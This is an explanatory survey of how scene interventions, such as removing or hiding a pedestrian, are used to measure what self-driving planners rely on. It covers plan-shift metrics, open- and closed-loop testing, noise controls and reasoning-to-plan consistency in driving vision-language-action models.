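# Measuring the effect of scene interventions on driving behavior

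## What a scene intervention can show about a driving model

A scene intervention tests self-driving software by changing one element of a traffic scene, such as a pedestrian, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how the software drives in the two versions. If the driving differs, the model relies on that element, meaning that its driving depends on it. Researchers often call this method counterfactual analysis, which *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) describes as a controlled change to one input with all the others fixed.

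Scene interventions are useful because a model can avoid collisions without responding to the scene. For example, a model that only ever plans to drive a short distance will rarely reach a pedestrian, even if it ignores them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that such a model can score as well as one that yields, but that the two behave very differently once the scene changes.

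### What a planner takes in and puts out

Developers train most current driving models to imitate recordings of a human driver or a rule-based expert program. The model's planner decides where the ego vehicle (the vehicle the model is driving) should go. It outputs a plan, which is the vehicle's intended path and speed over the next few seconds, usually given as a list of future positions called waypoints.

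A driving model's input may include camera images, laser scans, maps, route commands and the vehicle's own speed. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner with simpler input, built for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Instead of camera images, the planner receives a list of nearby objects, each a box with a position, a heading and a class such as "pedestrian", plus a road map, the speed limit and 20 route points one metre apart. It returns eight waypoints a quarter of a second apart and 20 path points one metre apart. The path points determine the steering, and only the third and fourth waypoints determine the speed.

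Early learned planners output steering commands directly. Waypoints replaced these commands largely because waypoints are easier to check. As Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a tester can compare a planned path with obstacles and road edges, whereas the effect of a steering command depends on the vehicle's state.

### Why planning error does not reveal reliance

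The standard score for a plan is its planning error, the distance between the plan and what a human driver did from the same spot. This error is easy to compute but a poor guide to what the plan depends on, partly because the human's path was only one of several safe ones, and partly because where a vehicle goes in the next few seconds depends largely on its present motion. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding on nuScenes, a commonly used set of recorded drives, that deleting the model's perception input left the planning error almost unchanged.

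Yang and colleagues erased a pedestrian from real nuScenes frames and ran six released models on both versions. No model's planning error changed by more than 0.07 m. SimLingo's error was 3.28 m with the pedestrian and 3.35 m without, yet its plans were the least steady of the six when the erased pedestrian had required no reaction. Guo and colleagues found a similar result with another planner, SparseDrive. When they suppressed objects that influenced its plans but could not physically affect the vehicle, its standard scores changed by less than 0.1 m.

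The plan shift is the distance between two plans from the same model, one made with the intervention and one without. Planning error, the distance between a plan and the human driver's path, can't change by more than the plan shift, but it can stay the same while the plan shift is large. Suppose a plan runs one metre to the left of the human's path when a pedestrian is in the frame, and one metre to the right when the pedestrian is removed. The planning error is one metre both times, but the plan has moved two metres.

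Checking that a driving model detects a pedestrian is not enough to show that it will avoid them. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), 71% to 85% of the collisions involved objects that the planner had detected, and only 10.6% to 20.7% involved objects it had missed.

### The paired comparison

To measure reliance, the tester runs the same model twice on the same moment, once with the element and once without it, and subtracts:

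effect = Y(with) − Y(without)

Y is any outcome the tester chooses, such as the planned speed, the clearance (the gap between the ego vehicle and another road user, net of their sizes), or whether there is a collision (1 if so, 0 if not). With planned speed as Y, an effect of −2 m/s means that the model plans to drive 2 m/s slower because the pedestrian is there. When Y is the whole plan, the subtraction gives a difference at each waypoint, and the overall size of those differences is the plan shift. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the plan shift. This definition is workable but narrow, since it covers only the plan and nothing that happens afterwards.

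We can say that a model drove differently because of the scene intervention only if nothing else differed between the two runs. Speed, route, recent history and any randomness inside the model have to match. DiffusionDrive, another of the six models, generates its plans from random noise, so Yang and colleagues gave both runs the same noise.

To remove an object from the input of an object-level planner, the tester deletes one entry from a list. Camera images are harder to edit because something has to fill the gap. *What Do They See?* (2026) pairs each original image with copies that each lack one object, and fills the gap with realistic background because the model might react to a black or blurred patch instead of the object's absence. Yang and colleagues checked their edits with a separate detection program, which found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited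 ones. For models that use several cameras, they kept only frames in which the pedestrian appeared only in the front view, so that a pedestrian removed from one camera's image would not still be visible in another's.

The object to remove also needs to be chosen with care, because the effects on two models are not directly comparable if each loses a different object from the same scene. This can happen in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), which studies models that put their reasoning into words and removes whichever object a model's reasoning identifies as important.

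### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the model plans from recorded input, and its plan is never carried out. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan, and the result determines the model's next input. Closed-loop testing is closer to real driving, where, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) puts it, every scene a driver meets follows from what it did before, including its errors.

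Testing a scene intervention involves a trade-off between keeping the two runs in a pair closely matched and capturing the full effect of the edit. An open-loop pair matches exactly, but it covers only one decision. It cannot show accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake, the three gaps that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists. It also cannot show whether more cautious driving reduces progress. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, notes that the recording fixes how far the vehicle gets, so a trade-off between progress and safety can appear only in closed loop. A closed-loop pair matches at the start and then diverges. The divergence is part of what the tester wants to measure, but it also introduces differences that have little to do with the edited object.

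Several benchmarks fall in between, which is not always clear from their names. NAVSIM simulates the consequences of a plan to score it, but according to *LaWanle* (2026), the model never receives a view that its own plan produced. *DriveE2E* (2025) does generate such views, but the other road users replay recorded movements and cannot react. For example, a pedestrian keeps walking at the recorded pace even if the vehicle fails to stop.

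It is unclear how far open-loop results carry over to closed-loop driving. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the first systematic analysis found that open-loop trajectory scores do not predict closed-loop performance, and later work found a regular relation within one family of models that does not hold across families. These studies concern overall scores, not the effects of single objects, so they are a reason for caution about open-loop interventions but do not settle whether the results carry over.

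### One pedestrian, three questions

In a hypothetical scene, an ego vehicle travels at 8 m/s and a pedestrian stands at the kerb 20 m ahead, 1.5 m clear of the vehicle's side. The tester erases the pedestrian and compares how the model drives in the two scenes.

An open-loop test is enough to establish whether the model's plan moved. For example, if the two-second plan ends 16 m ahead without the pedestrian and 14 m ahead with the pedestrian, the plan moved by 2 m at its last waypoint.

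A change in the model's plan does not necessarily change the driving. If the controller works like the one in PlanT 2.0, it takes its speed from the third and fourth waypoints. A slowdown planned after those waypoints does not affect the speed yet, and the model makes a new plan a fraction of a second later. If every new plan puts the slowdown equally far ahead, the vehicle never slows. Only a test that carries out the plans can rule this out.

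Whether a change in driving behavior changes the danger depends on what the pedestrian does next. Suppose the vehicle really does slow, from 8 to 7 m/s. If the pedestrian stays put, the vehicle still passes 1.5 m away. If the pedestrian steps out, the lower speed matters because the vehicle, braking at 6 m/s², stops in 4.1 m instead of 5.3 m. The tester therefore has to decide what the pedestrian will do before measuring anything. The direction of the change also matters, since a plan can shift by 2 m either towards a pedestrian or away.

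Reliance is safety-relevant when it changes how close the vehicle comes to a collision or another hazard. A plan shift unrelated to any hazard is an incidental plan change. The size of the shift does not determine which of the two it is.

A driving model can be working correctly when a scene intervention leaves its plan unchanged. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, at a junction. A car about to cross Autoware's path moved the plan by 6.1 m on average, while a car that stopped and yielded moved it by 0 m. An earlier human-labelled dataset counts a yielding car as important. Its labels record potential danger, whereas the plan shift measures influence on the plan, so a study that reports "relevant" objects may mean either. Lusvarghi et al. deliberately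 use the broader sense, impact on driving, and leave safety to narrower definitions.

### Hiding an object and removing it

A tester can "take the pedestrian away" by hiding the pedestrian from the model, which leaves a person on the road for the vehicle to hit. The tester can instead remove the pedestrian from the world, which also removes the hazard.

In an open-loop test, both edits can give the planner exactly the same input and so produce the same plan shift. Their effects differ when the outcome being measured is danger. The table shows the number of collisions for two imaginary planners when a pedestrian is standing in the vehicle's path.

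| Planner | Pedestrian present and visible | Pedestrian hidden from the model | Pedestrian removed from the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for pedestrians | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not respond to pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hiding the pedestrian gives an effect of 0 − 1 = −1 for the planner that brakes, since its response to the pedestrian prevented a collision, and 1 − 1 = 0 for the planner that does not respond. Removing the pedestrian gives 0 for the planner that brakes and +1 for the other. Hiding therefore tests whether safety depends on the model's information about the object, while removal measures how much danger or delay the object's presence adds, given how the model drives. If a tester removes the pedestrian and finds no effect on collisions, the planner may have yielded perfectly, or the car may have been going to miss the pedestrian anyway.

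*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) hid all but one vehicle from a rule-based expert driver in CARLA, while the rest of the traffic stayed on the road. The expert kept 29% of its normal driving score when the visible vehicle was the nearest one, and 97% when it was the one the paper's learned planner ranked as most important. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) also gives the planner distorted or incomplete object boxes but counts collisions against the real objects. Even a brief disappearance can cause a collision. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds but stayed on the road, and 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision.

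Published labels for these tests can be misleading. Yang and colleagues write of deleting the pedestrian, but by the distinction above they run a hiding test, because they measure both plans against the path the pedestrian took in the recording.

In closed-loop simulation, removing a pedestrian can also change the traffic the ego vehicle meets, because simulated cars that had stopped for the pedestrian now drive on. Hiding the pedestrian only from the driving model preserves the other road users' reactions.

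### Adding, moving and altering

Removing objects can test only the effect of what is already in the scene. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserts hypothetical objects into the planner's input to find where an unseen object would change its action. The paper compares this to a driver checking the blind spot before changing lanes, because a car there would change the decision. Measuring only changes in action can miss dangerous objects, because when the paper's braking controller is already braking as hard as it can, no added object changes its action.

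Moving and altering objects can show which aspects of an object the model responds to. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a construction site from the ego vehicle's lane into the opposite one, and PlanT 2.0 still planned a swerve around it. When they put the obstacle back but removed the traffic cones behind the warning sign, the planner ignored the sign. These edits showed that the planner responds to cones, wherever they stand, while simply removing the site would have shown only that it responds to construction sites. Interventions can also change things other than objects. When the researchers raised the speed limit, the planned stopping point moved closer to a crossing pedestrian.

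### The order of choices

The tester chooses the outcome first, because it determines most of the other choices. To support a claim about danger, the tester needs to measure the outcome against a hazard, and usually to hide the object instead of removing it. The tester then chooses controls, which are edits that should not change the driving, to measure how much the plan shifts when nothing relevant has changed. Last, the tester chooses an open-loop test for a claim about a decision or a closed-loop test for a claim about its consequences.

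The next step is to choose scenes that give the model a reason to react. At the recorded speeds, Yang and colleagues found that the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person in only 53 of 1,476 combinations of model and scene. The last step is to decide which objects to change, and whether to change them one at a time or together. If two approaching cars each block a left turn, removing either one leaves the ego vehicle waiting, so a test that removes one car at a time would count both as irrelevant.

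## Measuring how far the plan moves

The plan shift is the easiest effect of a scene intervention to record, because it takes two runs of the planner and no simulator. Its size depends on how the tester measures it, and one reasonable measure can show a shift when another shows none.

### Average and final displacement

Each waypoint in a plan belongs to a fixed moment, such as half a second from now, so a tester can pair the waypoints of two plans by time. Call the waypoints planned without the object p₁ to p_T, and those planned with it q₁ to q_T. The two standard measures are:

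average displacement = (‖q₁ − p₁‖ + … + ‖q_T − p_T‖) / T

final displacement = ‖q_T − p_T‖

Here ‖q − p‖ is the straight-line distance between points p and q. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 8 m/s, a pedestrian stands at the right-hand kerb, and the planner outputs four waypoints half a second apart. With the pedestrian in the scene, the vehicle slows and moves left. Positions and distances are in metres.

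| Time | Plan without pedestrian (forward, left) | Plan with pedestrian (forward, left) | Shift backward | Shift left | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.0, 0 | 4.0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 8.0, 0 | 7.7, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 s | 12.0, 0 | 11.2, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 s | 16.0, 0 | 14.4, 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The average displacement is (0 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 2.0) / 4 = 0.875 m, and the final displacement is 2.0 m. The final displacement is usually larger because both plans start from the same place and then spread apart. *What Do They See?* removed single objects from the camera image of Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1. Removing a car produced an average displacement of 0.35 m and a final displacement of 0.98 m, while removing a bus produced 0.66 m and 1.89 m.

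Final displacement alone can miss a manoeuvre. If a plan swerves around something and returns to its lane, with displacements of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 m, the average displacement is 0.5 m but the final displacement is zero.

Many papers call these measures "average displacement error" and "final displacement error" (ADE and FDE), terms that usually refer to planning error. So readers have to check whether the second path in the comparison came from the same model or from a human driver.

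### Separating timing from geometry

Displacement mixes where the vehicle goes with when it gets there. Suppose that in the new plan the vehicle brakes briefly, loses one second, and then continues along the same path at 10 m/s. From then on, every waypoint lies 10 m behind the matching waypoint in the original plan, so the displacement is 10 m although the path has not changed. Moving 1 m sideways to give a pedestrian more room produces a displacement of only 1 m. *ChairNav* (2026), a study of self-driving wheelchairs, reports sideways displacement separately because it determines whether the wheelchair stays on the sidewalk and clears obstacles.

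To separate the two parts, the tester takes the difference between paired waypoints, (dx, dy), and rotates it by the heading ψ of the reference plan at that moment:

forward part = dx cos ψ + dy sin ψ

sideways part = dy cos ψ − dx sin ψ

In the example above, the heading is straight ahead, so the two parts are the table's columns, which average 0.675 m backward and 0.55 m left. They don't add up to 0.875 m because at each waypoint they are the two short sides of a right triangle. *Physical spline for denoising object trajectory data* (2025) splits position errors the same way and notes that accuracy typically has to be higher sideways, because sideways position determines whether an object is in the lane.

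On a bend, the measured sideways shift depends on the choice of heading. ChairNav measures sideways distance from the direction the wheelchair points when it makes the plan. Suppose a vehicle turns left at 5 m/s on a curve with a 10 m radius. In that fixed frame, a one-second delay appears after three seconds as a sideways shift of 4.7 m and a forward shift of only 1.6 m, even though both plans follow the same curve. Updating the heading at each waypoint removes most of this false sideways shift. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) removes all of it by turning the reference plan into a path with a point every 0.1 m and projecting both plans onto it. The sideways shift is then the distance from the path, and the forward shift is the difference in distance travelled along it. In a scene intervention, either plan could be the reference, but the one that travels farther is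 the safer choice because a plan to stand still has no path to project onto.

Comparing plans at equal distances instead of equal times also removes the effect of timing. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) does this every 10 m.

Some planners, such as PlanT 2.0, already output speed and path separately. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use PlanT 2.0 and record two effects for each object they remove: the change in planned speed in m/s, and the average displacement in metres between the paths planned with and without the object. In their example, a slow car ahead on a road with one lane in each direction may change the planned speed but not the path, while the same car with a free lane beside it may change the path but not the speed. They count an object as relevant if either effect exceeds its noise floor. The path measure is limited because PlanT 2.0's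 path points cover only 20 m, which is 2.5 seconds of driving at 8 m/s but one second at 20 m/s.

Without such a split, even a clear result can be hard to interpret. In *What Do They See?*, removing a red traffic light moved Alpamayo 1's plan by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green one, probably because a waiting vehicle now plans to set off. That would shift the plan almost entirely forward, but a swerve of the same size would produce the same average displacement.

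### Horizon, speed and relative change

The same change in driving produces a larger displacement in a plan that reaches further into the future. If an object makes the model brake 1 m/s² harder, the plans with and without the object are 2 m apart after two seconds and 8 m apart after four. Horizons vary widely between models. PlanT 2.0 plans two seconds ahead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests a camera-based planner that plans five seconds ahead. To compare two such models, the tester should cut both plans to the shorter horizon.

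Speed has a similar effect. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested models that forecast the path of the vehicle that made the recording. They deleted every road user that none of their five human labellers had marked as influencing the driver, and found that the forecasts changed more when the vehicle was moving faster.

Testers often report relative change instead, but the result depends on what they divide by. Roelofs and colleagues divided by each model's original error. The error changed by 0.067 to 0.226 m per scene in absolute terms, and by 25% to 38% in relative terms. One version of MultiPath++ had the largest absolute change but the smallest relative change, because its original error was the largest, at 0.900 m. Dividing by original error therefore makes an inaccurate model look steady. If testers divide by the planned distance, the ratio becomes very large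 when the vehicle is barely moving.

These figures also understate how far the forecasts moved, because they measure only changes in error. Roelofs and colleagues did take the absolute change in each scene before averaging, which kept increases and decreases in error from cancelling out. Deleting the irrelevant road users brought the forecast closer to the human's path in 43% of scenes. For the standard MultiPath++, the mean error rose by only 0.019 m, while the average absolute change was 0.141 m.

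### Models that output many plans

Some models draw a set of sampled plans from random noise, and an intervention then changes one set into another. The tester can compare the sets in several ways:

- The **distance between mean plans** averages the samples in each set, waypoint by waypoint, and takes the displacement between the two averages.
- The **closest-sample distance** is the smallest displacement between any plan in one set and any plan in the other.
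- The **matched distance**, or Wasserstein distance, pairs each plan in one set with exactly one in the other so that the total displacement is as small as possible, and then averages over the pairs.

*What Do They See?* uses mean plans rather than the closest sample, because a set can contain one plan near the original by chance, which would hide a real change in all the others. But mean plans also have a serious weakness. Suppose an obstacle stands in the road, and half the samples pass 2 m to its left and half 2 m to its right. When the tester removes the obstacle, all the samples go straight. Every plan has moved by 2 m, but the mean plan goes straight both times, so the distance between means is zero. The original mean plan also runs through the obstacle, which none of the original samples does.

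The table compares the measures in this case and in two others, counting the sideways distance at the obstacle.

| Before the edit | After the edit | Between means | Closest sample | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 2 m left, half 2 m right | All straight | 0 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| All straight | 90% 2 m left, 10% straight | 1.8 m | 0 m | 1.8 m |
| Half 2 m left, half 2 m right | 90% 2 m left, 10% 2 m right | 1.6 m | 0 m | 1.6 m |

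The matched distance is never smaller than either of the others, so a tester who reports only one figure should prefer it. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) uses it for forecasts of pedestrians' paths. Two sets of random samples differ even when the scene is unchanged, so the study compares this distance with the distances between repeated sets of samples for the unedited scene.

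If the tester can fix the random noise, as Yang and colleagues did with DiffusionDrive, a simpler option is to compare the two plans generated from the same noise and average the difference over many draws. In the obstacle case, this also gives 2 m.

Roelofs and colleagues compared their sets of six forecasts by area. They drew each set on a grid of half-metre squares and divided the number of squares that both sets touched by the number that either touched. A result of 1 means the sets cover the same ground, and 0 means they do not overlap. This measure does not account for each forecast's probability or speed, although a slower plan still lowers the overlap because it covers less road. It would also not detect the change in the table's last row, where the plans follow the same two routes and only their shares change.

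Other planners generate many candidate plans but drive only one. The planner of Gagvani and colleagues proposes 50, and a learned scorer selects one. A small edit can produce a large plan shift by making the scorer select a different candidate. An edit that moves the other 49 candidates may also leave the selected plan unchanged. When Gagvani and colleagues alter the model's internal features, they therefore track the selected plan and the spread of the candidates separately. The selected plan matters more for a claim about driving because the vehicle follows it.

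### Planner-centric divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced an early measure that compares whole distributions of plans. They wanted to grade object detectors by how much their mistakes would change the driving. Their planner divides the area around the vehicle into squares 0.3 m wide and, for each quarter-second of the next four seconds, gives the probability that the vehicle will be in each square. They run it once with the true objects, which gives probabilities P, and once with the detected objects, which gives Q. The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, is

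PKL = sum over all times and squares of P × log(P / Q)

PKL is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it would detect the left-or-right case that a comparison of mean plans misses. But it does not measure how far the plan moves. If P puts the vehicle in one square with certainty and Q gives that square a probability of 0.01, that moment adds log 100, or about 4.6, whether the rest of Q's probability is one metre away or thirty.

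In what amounts to a scene intervention, Philion and colleagues also deleted each true object in turn and recalculated PKL to rank the objects by importance. The nearest object did not always rank first. To check PKL against human judgement, they picked 75 pairs of detection errors on which PKL and a standard detection score disagreed, and asked online workers which errors were more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This is evidence that PKL is better than a score that does not depend on the driving situation, though some of the workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

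Later work found limitations in PKL. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied it to all entries in a detection contest and found that it depended heavily on the vehicle's speed. One detector's median PKL was 0.14 when the vehicle stood still, 1.18 at 2 to 4 m/s, and 0.26 at 10 to 12 m/s. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, objected that the size of a plan change is a poor guide to how bad the change is, since a slight detour that hits a traffic cone is worse than a long one that avoids it. They proposed measuring the change in the planner's estimates of how good each action is, which works only for planners that calculate such estimates.

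Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, directly tested whether plan shift predicts collisions in closed loop. They connected 16 object detectors to the planner PlanT in CARLA and measured how far each detector's mistakes displaced the plan. Average displacement had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, and final displacement had a correlation of 0.65. Average precision, an ordinary detection score that ignores the planner, correlated more strongly, at 0.90. The study used one planner and compared whole detectors, so it does not show how well plan shift works for single objects. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which evaluates forecasts of other road users, also found that displacement errors match poorly with the effect on planning, and combined them with a measure of how varied the forecasts are.

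### Plan shift as a share of camera blanking

A plan shift of 0.5 m is hard to judge without knowing how far the model's plan moves in response to other changes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues use the model's own plan shift when its cameras are blank as the reference. They tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, four models that write out their reasoning before they plan. In one experiment they edited the written reasoning and left the images alone, and in another they removed an object from the images.

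The text edits deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, swapped in a decision from another scene, rewrote the decision as a different one, or negated it. Because a model may react to any change of wording, the researchers also paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning, and subtracted that response:

effect of an edit = plan shift from the edit − plan shift from the paraphrase

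The researchers ran each test with three random seeds, and each comparison kept the scene and seed the same. The table gives the average displacement in metres, followed in brackets by that displacement as a share of the blanking shift. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are the sets of recorded scenes.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blank |
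|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 (19%) | 0.393 (17%) | 0.012 (1%) | 0.196 (8%) | 0.016 (1%) | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 (7%) | 0.194 (8%) | 0.022 (1%) | −0.018 (−1%) | 0.107 (4%) | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 (26%) | 0.440 (17%) | 0.112 (4%) | 0.261 (10%) | 0.037 (1%) | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 (7%) | 0.027 (1%) | 0.070 (2%) | 0.483 (15%) | 0.101 (3%) | 3.24 |
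| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 (0%) | 0.098 (3%) | 0.475 (14%) | 0.639 (19%) | 0.600 (18%) | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded mainly to whether there was any meaningful text. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler produced 15.65% of the blanking shift on average, while changing the decision produced 3.26%. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. The three edits that changed the decision each produced between 14.48% and 19.46% of the blanking shift, while deleting the text produced almost none. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the rewritten decision.

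The paraphrase subtraction is a sensible control, but it compares only the sizes of two shifts, not their directions. If a paraphrase moves the plan 0.3 m left and a rewritten decision moves it 0.3 m right, the calculated effect is zero, although the two plans are 0.6 m apart. ORION's −0.018 m therefore shows only that the rewritten decision moved the plan about as far as a paraphrase did, not that the model ignored the decision. Measuring the distance between the plan produced with the rewritten decision and the plan produced with the paraphrase would settle this.

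Manalu and colleagues tested object removals on every model except ORION, editing out the object that the model's reasoning had named, along with its shadows and reflections. There were 157 such objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasoning consistently left out the removed object, but the plans did not always follow that reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its plan stayed about the same. The paper describes these results in words and gives no plan shifts for them, so its figures measure how much the plans depend on the text, not on any object.

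A further check used unedited scenes in which the model had said it would move left or right. AutoVLA's plan ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. So the model whose plans moved most when its stated decision changed had plans that ended on the stated side slightly less than half the time, about as often as expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may come from judging a plan by the side on which it ends, since on a road that curves right, a nudge to the left within the lane can still end on the right.

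### What the blanking scale makes comparable

Dividing by the blanking shift removes the units and reduces the influence of the planning horizon, since a longer horizon increases both the edit's shift and the blanking shift. Some of that influence remains. When Alpamayo-1.5's decision was rewritten, the effect was 19% of the blanking shift in average displacement but 23% in final displacement. Within one model and one set of scenes, the scaled distances work well for ranking edits, though the raw distances give the same ranking. Scaling also makes little difference to comparisons between models here, because all five blanking shifts lie between 2.37 and 3.28 m.

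Expressing a plan's shift as a share of the blanking shift can mislead when models depend on their cameras to different degrees. Suppose removing a pedestrian moves the plans of two models by 0.3 m each, and blanking moves one by 3 m and the other by 0.6 m. The shares are 10% and 50%, although both models responded equally to the pedestrian. The second share is larger only because that model uses its cameras less. This could easily happen with real models. Gagvani and colleagues found that the camera image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in their planner's internal features, and another 18.5% in combination with other inputs. The intended route alone explained 26.1%, and the vehicle's recent motion 24.0%.

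A blanked image is also an unusual input. A model may respond to it by stopping or by continuing as before, and neither response shows how much the model normally uses the image. The response may differ between black, grey and noisy images, and Manalu and colleagues do not say which they used. Other interventions can also shift the plan more than blanking does. In a comparable case, PKL averaged 54.63 when the planner received no detected objects, but reached 216.7 when Guo, Caesar and colleagues surrounded the vehicle with ten false cars 3 m away.

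A small share is not necessarily a fault, because the models still received the image of the road during the text edits. If the edited text describes the way as clear but the image shows a pedestrian on the crossing, the safe response is to ignore the text, and a model that did so would score close to zero.

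## Separating an object's effect from noise

Removing an object may shift a plan by 0.3 m, but running the model again on the unedited scene may shift it just as far. The noise floor is the plan shift that appears when nothing relevant to driving has changed. A tester can attribute a shift to an object only if the shift exceeds that floor. The table lists the main sources of noise and a control for each.

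| Source of noise | How it shifts the plan | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model draws different random numbers in the two runs | Use the same seeds for both versions, and repeat the unedited scene with other seeds |
| Traces of the edit | The model reacts to a flaw in the edited image | Apply the same edit to a patch of empty road |
| Input order | The plan depends on the order in which the model receives the objects | Shuffle the order without changing the objects |

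Averaging plan shifts over many runs does not remove the noise, because a distance is never negative. Suppose random sampling scatters a waypoint with a standard deviation of 0.5 m forward and 0.5 m sideways. Two runs of the same scene then place that waypoint 0.89 m apart on average. Subtracting the noise afterwards ignores direction, as does subtracting the response to a paraphrase. If noise moves the waypoint 1 m forward and the object's removal moves it 0.5 m left, the total shift is 1.12 m, only 0.12 m more than the noise alone. It is better to average the plans over many runs before measuring the distance. With 16 runs of each version, the average distance due to noise falls from 0.89 m to 0.22 m.

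### Random sampling

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured how a model's random sampling affects a simulated robot arm. They ran the arm three times from each starting scene on four tasks. Depending on the task, some runs succeeded and others failed in 39% to 60% of scenes. On one task, they also fixed the seed, which determines the random numbers the model draws, and the three runs then had the same outcome in all 100 scenes.

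Random variation can look like an effect, especially when a test starts from failures. Sheng and colleagues tested a program that takes over when a robot arm stalls. When they repeated failed runs of a hammering task, 63.5% succeeded with the program, but 43.2% succeeded even without it. Similarly, if a tester collects scenes in which a driving model hit something, removes an object from each and runs them again, some of the collisions will disappear only because the reruns use new random numbers. The tester can find out how many by also rerunning the unedited scenes.

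Using the same seed for both versions of a scene reduces this noise. When the outcome Y is a single number such as planned speed, the variance of the effect is

variance of effect = variance of Y(with) + variance of Y(without) − 2 × covariance

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026), which concerns simulations in fields such as epidemiology and economics, explains that shared random inputs make the covariance between two outcomes positive and so reduce the variance of their difference. Suppose each outcome has a standard deviation of 1 m/s. If the outcomes are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 m/s. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.45 m/s. Achieving the same precision with independent outcomes would take ten times as many runs.

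Two simulation runs with the same seed can still use different random numbers for the same events. Simulators often take all their random numbers from a single stream. If a simulated pedestrian uses one number at every step, each later number goes to a different road user when the pedestrian is removed, and the two runs stop matching. Tying each random number to the event that uses it prevents this.

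If both versions of a scene share a single random seed, the test shows the effect for only one draw, which may be unusual, so the tester needs several seeds. Running both versions in the same session also helps. When Sheng and colleagues launched identical code eleven times, the arm's success rate varied by 14.5 percentage points, more than they could explain by chance.

### Traces left by the edit

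An edited image can suggest a false effect if the model reacts to a flawed patch, or hide a real one if the model responds to a leftover shadow as if the object were still there. Manalu and colleagues therefore discarded edits with visible flaws or traces of the object, such as the red glare of a removed car's tail lights. They also had five people rate three editing tools. The tool that removes shadows and glare along with the object scored 4.61 out of 5, while the other two scored 3.40 and 3.65.

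Measuring how strongly a model reacts to an edit requires a control edit, because human ratings cannot show this. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used the same editor to remove an object from 500 images and, separately, to reproduce those images unchanged. The study tested a model that answers questions about images, not a driving model. It measured how far each edit shifted the probabilities of the model's possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

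| How the model answered | Image reproduced unchanged | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, then explained | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Reasoned, then answered | 0.079 | 0.138 |

The effect of reproducing the image was 36% as large as the effect of removing the object in one case and 57% as large in the other. A tester who ran only the removals would have attributed too much of the effect to the objects.

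Having the editor reproduce an image is an incomplete control for removing an object, because the editor does not have to invent any background. A closer control has the editor refill a patch of empty road the size and shape of the object, at a similar place in the image. In *What Do They See?*, the object whose removal shifted the plan most in each scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the object with the next-largest effect covered 13,932. Large objects may well matter more to driving, but removing them also changes more of the image. Control edits of equal size can separate the object's effect from the effect of changing that much of the image.

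Guo and colleagues removed objects from SparseDrive by setting the objects' internal features to zero and rerunning only the planning stage. They also cleared the planner's memory before each frame so that earlier frames could not affect the result. This method avoids the artifacts that image editing can leave, though a row of zeros may itself be an unusual input.

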